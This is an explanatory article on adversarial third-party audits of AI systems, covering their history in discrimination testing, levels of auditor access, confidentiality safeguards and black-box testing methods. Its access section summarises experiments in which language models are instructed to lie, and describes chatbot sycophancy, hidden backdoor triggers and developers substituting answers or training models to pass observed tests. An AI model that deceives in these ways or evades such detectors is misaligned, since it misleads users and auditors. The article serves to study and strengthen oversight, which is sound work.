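# Adversarial third-party auditing of AI systems: testing how they work, how they are used and what data they rest on

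## What an adversarial third-party audit is

In an adversarial third-party audit, someone outside the company that built or runs an AI system examines the system and tests whether the company's account of it is true. The auditor may be a regulator, a university group, a newsroom, a non-profit or a specialist firm. Such auditors have examined search engines, hiring software, face recognition and ride-hailing prices. More recently, researchers have proposed similar scrutiny for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

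In an early case, Google had said publicly that it would never use fixed rules to put its own services at the top of its search results. In 2010 the researcher Benjamin Edelman searched for health-related keywords and found that Google Health came first every time. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google changed its algorithm after the finding drew publicity, and that its own services then stopped coming first. The paper refers only to what "appear to be" fixed rules, which is fair caution because searches can reveal a pattern in the results but not the code that produced it.

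### The parts of an audit

Edelman's test had an examiner, a claim, evidence and a published finding, and most definitions of an audit ask for some version of these.

The auditor measures the system against a claim or standard. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe an audit as a comparison between how a product behaves and a clearly stated expectation of how it should behave. That expectation can come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own promises. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give examples from the American car industry. One federal agency tests whether vehicles meet safety rules, another checks the fuel economy figures that manufacturers must disclose, and outside testers check the claims that manufacturers make voluntarily to attract customers. Some auditors start from a less specific suspicion. *Algorithmic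 audits of algorithms, and the law*, a 2022 paper, calls an audit that checks one fixed statement a "Bobby" audit and an open-ended investigation a "Sherlock" audit.

An audit needs more evidence than a single odd result, because many platforms personalise what they show and one user's experience may have any number of causes. Sandvig and colleagues accept that individual trial and error can detect some forms of harm, but argue that various other problems can be found only through systematic statistical investigation.

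Audits most often fall short on publication. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) requires auditors to disclose at least part of their results and to reach a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. It also reports that most auditing efforts publish neither outcomes nor procedures, often because the client insists on confidentiality.

An algorithm is a set of rules that a computer follows. A model is an algorithm that a developer has fitted to a task using examples, which are called its training data. An AI system is the whole product. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* gives the example of a ride-hailing firm, whose system could consist of the app, the model inside it that predicts demand and adjusts prices, and the data pipelines. Deployment means making a system available for real use by customers or the company's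 own staff. A query is one input, such as a search term, a photograph or a question to a chatbot, that an auditor sends in order to record the output.

### What "adversarial" means

In auditing, "adversarial" describes the auditor's stance towards the developer's account of the system. The word usually has a different meaning in machine learning, where it describes inputs crafted to make a model fail, such as an image altered slightly so that software misidentifies it. An auditor may use such inputs among other tools, or may never need them.

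Auditing also differs in stance from red teaming, in which a team imitates attackers to find weaknesses. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) treats the two as separate mechanisms. Red teaming helps an organisation find its own vulnerabilities, while a third-party auditor tells people outside the organisation whether its claims are accurate.

An auditor can remain adversarial when the company cooperates. The hiring-software company pymetrics said that it checked each of its models against the four-fifths rule and retrained any that failed until they complied. Under this US guideline, every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate of the group with the highest. In 2020 a team at Northeastern University examined the company's source code to check whether it faithfully followed its stated procedure, according to the team's summary, *Algorithm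 Audits*. Wilson and colleagues (2021) call this a cooperative audit, in contrast to audits by a company's own employees and outside tests done without the company's knowledge.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out both honest error and significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now, even when a company is willing.

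### Who counts as a third party

Writers on auditing agree that a company's examination of its own product is an internal, or first-party, audit, but they disagree about almost everything else. Two hypothetical cases show how they differ. In the first, the company pays an outside firm and gives it access to company records. In the second, a newsroom or university group tests the product without the company's help.

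| Source | Paid outside firm with access | Newsroom or university without access |
|---|---|---|
| Eticas | Internal, or second-party, audit | Adversarial, or third-party, audit |
| Cen and Alur | External audit | Third-party audit |
| Raji and colleagues | Third-party audit by convention, if the firm is independent | External oversight, which is not conventionally an audit |
| Lam and colleagues | External audit if strict safeguards prevent conflicts of interest; otherwise internal | "Critical third-party audit", but not an audit in the usual sense |
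| Brundage and colleagues (2026) | Frontier AI audit, if the firm is independent and its access deep | Third-party assessment |

The 2020 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is similar to the last two rows on access, because its third-party auditors receive privileged and secured access to private information. *Addressing the regulatory gap*, a 2024 paper on European auditing, avoids the disagreement by treating research and civil society audits as a separate category, alongside risk assessments, conformity assessments, regulatory inspections and sociotechnical audits.

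Much of the disagreement comes from two different ideas of what an audit is for. Lam and colleagues take theirs from financial accounting, where investors want to know whether they can rely on a company's statements. An auditor must see enough of a system to vouch for it, so this kind of audit requires formal access. Eticas, like Sandvig and colleagues, works in the tradition of discrimination research, where the auditor wants to find out whether a hidden harm exists. An auditor trying to disprove a claim needs only enough access to produce a counterexample.

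It is therefore reasonable to require formal access for assurance, but outsiders' work can deserve attention without it. Raji and colleagues, who record the convention that excludes such work, credit outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm, and with lawsuits, moratoriums and product redesigns that followed. But outsiders can test only what they can reach, and Brundage and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer may run its most dangerous systems only inside the company, where tests of public products won't find them. A definition that covers audits with and without formal access has to rest on the auditor's independence and approach. The auditor must not belong to the audited company or have a stake in the result, and must test the company's account against independently gathered evidence. It is still disputed whether an auditor paid by the company can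 meet that condition.

### Workings, use and data

An auditor can investigate how a system works, how people use it, or what data it rests on. Evidence about one of these rarely settles questions about the others.

Testing how a system works shows what it does with a given input, such as whether it follows the rule the company describes, or whether its output changes when only the applicant's name changes. Auditors cannot learn this from the training data, which show only what the model might have learned. They cannot learn it from records of real decisions either if people helped make those decisions. Judges, for instance, follow the sentencing recommendations of risk-assessment software inconsistently, so the sentences alone do not reveal what the software recommended.

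Studying use scenarios shows how a system performs with the settings and habits of the people who operate it. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a dispute about such settings. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's face recognition software and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU should have used the 99% confidence threshold the company recommended for public safety work, which limits results to matches the software scores at 99% or above. The ACLU had used the default threshold of 80% and argued that real users would probably leave it there. Both sides could be right about the software, and more test photographs would not have settled the dispute, because the open question was how police departments use it. The paper cites research showing that some departments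 fed such systems composite sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes.

Examining the underlying data shows where it came from, whom it covers and whether the company had a right to it. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups", based on a test method it attributed to the ACLU. Raji and colleagues observe that the claim did not address how Clearview had obtained its face images. That practice drew legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union, against which even perfect accuracy would be no defence.

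In practice, testing how a system works overlaps with testing its data. Sandvig and colleagues note that no company's code will contain a line telling the computer to discriminate illegally. The harm may appear only when a particular algorithm processes a particular dataset, so an auditor who reads only the code can miss it.

### Origins in discrimination testing

The method grew out of efforts to document racial discrimination in the United States. In the 1940s and 1950s, civic organisations worked with researchers to measure how landlords, employers and others treated Black Americans. Civil rights statutes did not yet protect them, so the organisations had to rely on persuasion, which required facts.

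Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, explains that researchers turn to audit studies when surveys and interviews tempt people to give socially acceptable answers. Asking landlords whether they discriminated would have had this problem. The alternative was the paired test, which Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, trace to community audits of the 1950s. Two testers, matched so that race was the only readily apparent difference between them, asked the same housing provider about the same type of home, and each separately recorded how the provider had treated them. In the 1960s campaigners used such tests to expose discrimination and enforce new fair housing laws. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development began the first national study, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas, and found widespread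 discrimination against Black homeseekers.

Researchers then had to decide how to count. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the white tester received better treatment. The net measure subtracts the share in which the minority tester did:

net = (share favouring the white tester) − (share favouring the minority tester)

If the white tester fared better in 30 of 100 tests and the minority tester in 12, the gross figure would be 30% and the net figure 18%. The subtraction matters because chance also produces differences, such as when another customer rents the flat between the two visits. In a small part of the national study of 2000, researchers sent a third tester of the same race as one of the other two. The differences in treatment between same-race testers suggested that most, if not all, of the cases favouring minority testers were random. Most researchers therefore think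 the gross measure overstates discrimination. An auditor who compares an algorithm's treatment of two invented users has the same problem of telling bias from chance.

Researchers studying hiring later replaced live testers with fictitious résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, varying the applicants' names to signal race. This method gave researchers more control and larger samples, but showed them less of the hiring process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed the process as far as a job offer. An algorithm audit is similarly limited if it examines one score and ignores what people do with it.

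Sandvig and colleagues adapted the audit study to internet platforms in 2014. Their first example was SABRE, the flight reservation system American Airlines launched in 1960. Travel agents noticed that its first result was often an American flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system, and in 1984 regulators required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, whose code is too complex to interpret just by reading it. They proposed testing the platforms from outside, with automated queries, invented users or recruited volunteers.

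An algorithm auditor usually investigates a single powerful company, whereas housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was across many landlords and drew no conclusion about any one of them. The algorithm auditor's work is therefore closer to investigative journalism or a prosecution. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that algorithm audits have "an inherently oppositional character" and predicted organised resistance from the companies audited.

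### How an audit proceeds

Eticas, an auditing firm in Barcelona, has set out the most detailed procedure for audits conducted without the developer's cooperation. The procedure has six planning steps and three execution steps, and auditors may reorder or skip some of them.

Auditors begin by choosing a system that affects society and that they can access in some way. They study its legal and social context and identify the people who built it, run it and live with its effects. They then check whether they can legally obtain enough information. If they can, they form alliances with affected communities and decide on the scope, questions, methods and timetable. Finally, they collect and analyse data and recommend remedies to the company and to regulators.

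Eticas's audit of VioGén shows how these steps work when auditors have poor access. Spanish authorities use VioGén to rate the danger facing victims of gender-based violence, and the rating determines what protection a woman receives. Eticas could not obtain the system's database. It found a public record of homicide victims that included women killed by partners, and the Ana Bella Foundation, a civil society organisation, interviewed women who had experienced such violence. Homicide records can reveal cases where the system may have underestimated the danger, but they are much less useful for judging how well it rates the far larger number of women who survive.

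Alliances can also complicate an auditor's independence. Eticas examined the ride-hailing companies Uber, Cabify and Bolt in partnership with two organisations that campaign for workers' rights in the taxi sector, which competes with those companies. Eticas reported that the companies' pricing algorithms appeared to collude on some important city routes. Cabify denied this in Computer Weekly's *Eticas outlines approach to ‘adversarial’ algorithmic auditing*, saying that Spain's competition authority had confirmed in 2020 that the company did not set prices jointly with other technology firms. Prices that move together are a reason to investigate, but they could also reflect separate algorithms responding to the same demand. The partners' interest in the outcome gives readers more reason to want the data and methods published, though it does not make the price data wrong.

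According to Eticas's guide, adversarial audits identify instances of bias or inefficiency, press developers to respond and help regulators and the public ask better questions, but do not aim to assess a whole system comprehensively or conclusively. Iliyana Nalbantova, a researcher at the firm, told Computer Weekly that such an audit "raises flags". A documented failure can disprove a company's claim that its system never fails in that way, but auditors who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Findings also go out of date. Eticas found that TikTok picked up users' political interests more slowly than investigations in 2021 and 2022 had reported, and suggested that the company had since adjusted its recommendation system.

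## What access an auditor needs

An auditor who can only use a product as its customers do can document failures, but usually needs to see more of the system to explain them or rule out others. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels, terms borrowed from software testing, and add "outside-the-box" for material around the model.

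Chatbots and most other recent AI systems use neural networks, which pass each input through a series of layers that carry out simple calculations. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that govern those calculations. The activations are the intermediate results for a particular input, and a hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. In the last step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the system picks one.

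### The levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and see the outputs. According to NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report by a US government agency, inputs and outputs may be enough for a researcher to find out whether an application has discriminated unlawfully. Black-box testing cannot rule out a failure, because nobody can try every input.

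Companies can make black-box access more useful without revealing the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways. A company can give an auditor a model before its release, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or the ability to switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. It can also show the auditor the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Without such access, an auditor who gets a refusal may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard blocked the answer.

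Records of past use give an auditor less than black-box access, because the auditor cannot choose the inputs. Cen and Alur point to New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, which direct auditors to historical data and permit invented test cases only when there is too little of it. An auditor who invents test cases must be able to run them through the system.

Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, often the probabilities behind an output. These probabilities are most useful for studying rare events. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With access to the model's probabilities for that answer, the auditor can calculate the risk directly. The auditor still has to think of the answer first, and the probabilities do not explain why the model gives it.

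Researchers disagree about where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. An auditor can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples, to see whether an ability that the developer suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box when the auditor supplies the examples but does not control the training method. A report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore leaves readers unsure what the auditor could do.

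White-box access covers a model's weights, activations and gradients. Gradients measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly, so an auditor can use them to search for inputs that make the system fail. An auditor can also search the activations for signs of what the model has encoded about a user or a question. In one experiment, a team with the weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team limited to queries missed. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when auditors can run any procedure they like on the company's servers but cannot copy the weights.

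Even complete access to a model will not reveal where its data came from or what its developer knew. Those questions require outside-the-box access, and Cen and Alur explain what an auditor can learn from each kind of material:

- **Training data** can show that a group is missing or over-represented, but developers can build very different models from the same data.
- **The training procedure** can expose a questionable choice. Around 2017, one part of Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes", which unintentionally amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An earlier audit might have made Facebook justify the choice.
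- **The model's skeleton**, meaning its design without the weights, shows how the parts fit together. When X published the skeleton of its recommendation system, readers learned that it drew half of a user's content from accounts the user did not follow. They could not learn from it how the system would rank a given post.

For audits of leading AI developers, Brundage and colleagues (2026) say auditors should also be able to see incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and to interview staff. They also want compute accounting, which tracks a company's use of computing power to check for large undisclosed training runs. They concede this is technically difficult.

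Time also limits what an auditor can do with access. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments for developers, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, both released in 2025, had no more than a week. In that time, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. But if an evaluation runs longer, the developer may change the model before release, leaving the evaluators with results for an outdated version.

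### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets auditors only query a model and see its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and such guesses are unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With black-box access, auditors also cannot examine a filter separately from the model it protects. Asking a language model to explain itself does not help much, because its explanations tend not to match the reasoning that produced the answer.

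Their main example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics, but can only query it, can only collect conversations in which it appears not to. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier (a simple model that sorts items into categories) to predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't do this, the activations probably don't encode the user's politics, so the model can't adapt to them. This is stronger evidence than the conversations alone, although a better classifier might still succeed.

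White-box access also makes it easier to find failures. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, on open models to which they had full access, then found that the attacks worked on the closed ones. Auditors with only black-box access can also use attacks developed on open models, but a closed model may have weaknesses that open models don't.

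Cen and Alur ask instead what access an auditor could least do without, and answer that it is the ability to query the trained model. The model's outputs are evidence about the system itself, whereas data, procedures and designs are only suggestive. Queries also reveal little of the company's technology, and auditors can use them before release and to test situations that have not yet arisen. The same test works on systems of different designs and is easy to repeat. Repeating a test on human recruiters would require them to assess the same applications again, and they could hide their real preferences.

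Cen and Alur propose deciding how much further access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the company complies with the law, and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. A strict threshold makes the auditor less likely to wrongly accuse a compliant company but more likely to miss a real violation. Once the presumption and threshold are fixed, the auditor can use statistics to work out what evidence the test needs and whether queries can supply it. The burden of proof falls on the accuser if the auditor presumes compliance, but on the company if the auditor presumes a violation, which gives the company a reason to open its records.

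The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. But they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because an audit procedure meant for many systems cannot be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues worry more about weak audits, which can create unjustified trust in a system and shield it from further scrutiny.

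In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur's reasoning gives it some support on source code alone, since the same code can produce models that behave differently. But that reasoning doesn't count against showing auditors the weights, which belong to the particular model being audited.

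The results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice only if the company answers the auditor's queries with the same system, working in the same way, that its customers use. Cen and Alur go too far when they write that such results are guaranteed to be faithful without stating this condition.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) have since tested what happens when a company does not answer honestly. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, they measured how an auditor's success depends on access to the model, the number of queries and computing power, three factors that earlier work had mostly considered separately. They wanted to know whether an auditor who lacks one of these can make up for it with another.

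Goyal and colleagues used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor in their experiments. The probe receives the information that the access level allows and learns to answer the audit question from examples where the researchers know the correct answer. They trained probes for every combination of access level, number of queries and probe size (their measure of computing power), with 64 runs for each. They then drew curves connecting the combinations that performed equally well. Where a curve runs from high access and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries, or the reverse.

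**Fairness gaps.** The first task was to estimate a model's demographic parity gap, the difference between its average decisions for two groups:

gap = | average decision for group 1 − average decision for group 0 |

If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The team built 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with five input features, and rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training to produce a wide range of gaps. The probes received between 4 and 100 queries and answers.

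Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An error of 0.10 could make a serious disparity of 0.15 look small, so the number of queries matters in practice.

The result makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, which any auditor can see. If an auditor counts decisions for 50 people in each group and approval rates are near one half, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.10. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.01. The finding on computing power is less general, because the probes had to learn how to estimate the gap, whereas a human auditor can subtract one group's approval rate from the other's.

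**Substituted answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer responds to a query with the model's answer to a different input. The team trained 1,500 more small classifiers. For each substitution, they chose a similar input for which the model gave the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The probe had to tell honest answers from substituted ones.

Goyal and colleagues evaluated the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen substituted answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1.00 is perfect.

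Probes that saw only the model's decisions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. A bare "yes" or "no" contains no information about the input that produced it. On average, the raw score behind the decision added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though that figure includes probes that learned from a single query per model. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

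A careless developer would be much easier to catch. When the team chose substitutes without matching the model's confidence, the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection. The experiment did not test a developer who also forges the internal readings. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an output, because the forged readings would have to be consistent across many layers.

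**Lies by language models.** The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, all open-weight (anyone can download their weights). In the transcripts, a user asked whether a simple statement was true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

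The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes. Each row adds to the information in the row above.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave a slightly higher score (0.92) than 3,000 without any (0.90). More layers or larger probes added little. Results differed between models, however. For the Mistral model, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a higher score (0.88) than 100 with one (0.85). An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

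The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. These included denying knowledge to a user who stated a harmful purpose, deliberately choosing a different answer in a multiple-choice test, and misdescribing the model's own character. With all the transcripts and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the multiple-choice lies, probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Extra transcripts usually led to slightly worse results for probes with access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to detect the effect of an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for other reasons.

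These numbers are a weak basis for general rules. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers and synthetic data, and the third used a benchmark in which most lies followed an instruction to lie. The researchers also had the correct label for every training example, whereas a real auditor rarely has thousands of replies already marked as lies. However, a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same access.

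The broad pattern is more useful than the exact figures. A company that refuses to reveal its system's internals could offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, and the audit might lose little. But more queries would not help an auditor who suspects that the company is substituting answers. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit.

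### Confidentiality and ways to protect it

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets, violate the privacy of people in their data, or help someone steal or misuse a model. Researchers have demonstrated some of these risks. Charnock and colleagues report that an evaluator can work out details of a model's size and design by analysing its probabilities. Outsiders have also used ordinary query access to extract training data and to train rival models on the answers. To illustrate the privacy risk, NTIA gives the example of an auditor who may need personal data about loan applicants to check a lending system for discrimination. A malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers could also unintentionally carry knowledge between them.

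Casper and colleagues reply that confidentiality agreements, professional rules and penalties could reduce the risk of leaks by auditors to about the level that employees already pose. Employees may pose a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors. Casper and colleagues also observe that companies have less creditable reasons to resist, because an audit could uncover poor performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits.

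One way to protect secrets is to bring the auditor to the data. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes how US federal statistical research centres do this. Researchers enter without electronic devices, analyse sensitive data on a secure computer, submit their code and leave without the results. If the project passes review, an employee runs the code and sends them the results. Another precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities in person.

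*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site work the preferred format for evaluating general-purpose models, but "currently unfeasible". In 2026, however, outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating a security incident. On-site work protects the company's secrets better than the auditor's. If the company can watch the tests, it can later train its models to pass them, so Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the work.

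OpenMined, which develops privacy software, proposes that auditors work remotely and receive only approved answers. The company being audited loads its model and data onto a server, together with mock versions of both. The auditor downloads the mock versions, uses them to write the audit code, and submits it for approval. If the company approves the code, it runs on the real model and data, and the auditor receives only the result.

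The method can also combine data from organisations that do not trust each other. For instance, a company may not know its users' ethnicity, while another organisation does. Both can send their data to a secure enclave, a chip whose built-in secret key ensures that no other computer can read data encrypted for it. The chip also produces a fingerprint of the software it is running, so each organisation can check the program before sending anything. Each can also veto any use of its data.

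Remote queries have three weaknesses:

- **Refusals.** A company that approves every question can reject the embarrassing ones. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do.
- **Substitution.** The company could load a different model from the one it sells, a problem that cryptographic proofs aim to solve.
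- **Scale.** OpenMined's software has run in secure enclaves in a test with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Staged access is a compromise in which auditors see more when the stakes are higher. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels and match them to the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

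| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards and brief statements about internal test results | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as test methods and the measured performance of safety filters | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

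If the level of access depends on risk, someone has to judge the risk before the audit that is supposed to measure it. If the company makes that judgement, it can limit scrutiny by describing a release as a minor update. A regulator could set the level instead, or an auditor could start with limited access and have the right to ask for more if the first results cause concern.

### Matching access to the question

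The table below lists common audit questions and the least access an auditor needs to answer each one. Every row except the one on substituted answers assumes that the company gives the auditor genuine material.

| Audit question | Least access | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system produce a particular harmful answer? | Black-box | A failure to find one does not prove that it cannot |
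| How far apart are its average decisions for two groups? | Black-box, with enough queries | Whether the test inputs resemble real cases |
| Does the model lack an ability, or does a safeguard hide it? | Black-box, with refusal training and filters removed | Abilities that appear only with better prompts or further training |
| How likely is a particular rare answer? | Grey-box, with probabilities | Answers the auditor has not thought of |
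| Did the company substitute the answer to another input? | Grey-box for careless substitutions, hidden layers for careful ones | Forged internal readings, and results for large models |
| Is a language model lying? | Grey-box, with one hidden layer | Kinds of lie missing from the auditor's examples |
| Could further training restore a dangerous ability? | Permission to fine-tune | Training methods the auditor did not try |
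| Does the model contain a hidden trigger or objective? | White-box | Whatever current tools fail to detect |
| What is in the training data, and did the developer have a right to it? | Outside-the-box: the data and records of its origin | How the finished model behaves |
| Did the developer follow its own procedures? | Outside-the-box: documents, logs and interviews | Records the company has withheld |
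| Has the company trained models it has not disclosed? | Outside-the-box: records of computing use | False or incomplete records |

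## Testing how a system works from the outside

An auditor with black-box access has to work out how a system behaves from its inputs and outputs alone. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* gives the example of a flight search site that says it ranks flights by price. A single flight listed above a cheaper one would disprove the statement. But after 1,000 random searches without a violation, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of searches would produce one.

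When a company says its site ranks flights by "relevance", an auditor has no precise rule to check. The auditor can instead build and study a surrogate, a model trained on the system's recorded answers to imitate it. Researchers studying Uber recorded supply, demand, waiting times and prices, then fitted statistical models to predict the price multiplier for the next five minutes. A surrogate can predict the system's outputs well but work differently inside, so an auditor can learn little from it about how the company wrote its code.

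### Changing one attribute at a time

As in the housing tests, the auditor submits paired inputs that differ in only one attribute, such as an applicant's name, and measures how often the outputs differ.

Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, used names in a similar way to study online advertising. In 2012 she searched Google for her own name and saw an advertisement suggesting she had been arrested, although she had no arrest record. The same company's advertisement for a colleague's name did not mention arrests. Sweeney collected the advertisements Google showed for more than 2,000 real people's names. Danaë Metaxa and colleagues report in a 2021 survey of algorithm audits that the advertisements were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for names associated with Black people.

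Sweeney's test showed a difference but not its cause. Advertisers may have targeted certain names, or Google's system may have learned which wording attracted more clicks for each name.

The most common error with paired inputs is to change more than the intended attribute. A name that signals race may also suggest social class or a foreign background. Auditors can reduce this problem by using many names for each group and checking whether the result depends on any single name, but they cannot eliminate it.

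### Collecting what a platform shows

Search engines, marketplaces and social networks usually return a page of results rather than a single decision. Auditors collect these results by scraping them, using sock puppets (simulated users) or asking volunteers to share theirs.

**Scraping** means using a program to load web pages and copy their contents. The auditor keeps the search terms and account settings fixed and measures patterns in the results, such as where men and women appear in a ranking of workers. Some platforms also offer an API, an interface that lets programs request data directly. An API is less likely than a scraper to break when the page layout changes, but its results may differ from those on the website.

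The most common error in scraping is to treat a correlation as a cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), a British survey of auditing methods, describes a study of online hiring in which researchers could not obtain workers' locations. Customers may reasonably prefer workers who live nearby, but in segregated areas distance is correlated with race, so the researchers could not tell whether distance or race explained the results.

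**Sock puppets** are accounts or personas that the auditor controls. The auditor gives them the same behaviour except for the trait under study, and measures how the platform's responses differ. In one study of the *New York Times* website, some puppets clicked on random articles while others clicked on articles that particular Twitter users had shared. The researchers then compared the topics the site recommended to each.

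The most common error is to assume that a puppet's experience matches a real person's. Eticas warns that puppets lack the cookies and other data stored on a real user's device, and that a platform may flag them as suspicious and treat them differently. Researchers studying housing advertisements built a browsing history for each puppet from websites popular with the relevant demographic group. They then checked that the puppets received different advertisements in another category where they expected a difference. An auditor can also run two identical puppets to measure how much their results differ by chance, as housing researchers did with two testers of the same race.

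**Crowdsourced collection** gathers data from real users. The Markup, an American newsroom, paid more than 2,000 people to install a browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. The auditor then compares what different groups, such as Trump and Biden voters, see on the same platform over the same period.

The most common error is generalising from an unrepresentative panel. The recording tools usually work only on desktop computers, so they miss people who use a platform on their phones. The Markup also warned that its results did not prove that Facebook chose to target particular groups, because a user's friends and other factors affect the feed. A study of online prices made a simpler comparison. It collected prices from 340 shoppers through a browser extension and looked for cases where they had seen different prices for the same product.

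Auditors can also ask real people to do assigned tasks. Eticas recommends this for traits that are hard to imitate in software, such as a disability that affects how face recognition performs. Scraping and fake accounts may break a platform's terms of service, which creates legal risks in some countries.

### Comparing rival systems

An auditor can send the same inputs to several companies' systems and measure how their results differ. Because the inputs are the same, they cannot be the reason one system does better than another. The most common error is to compare only overall scores, which can hide poor results for a particular group.

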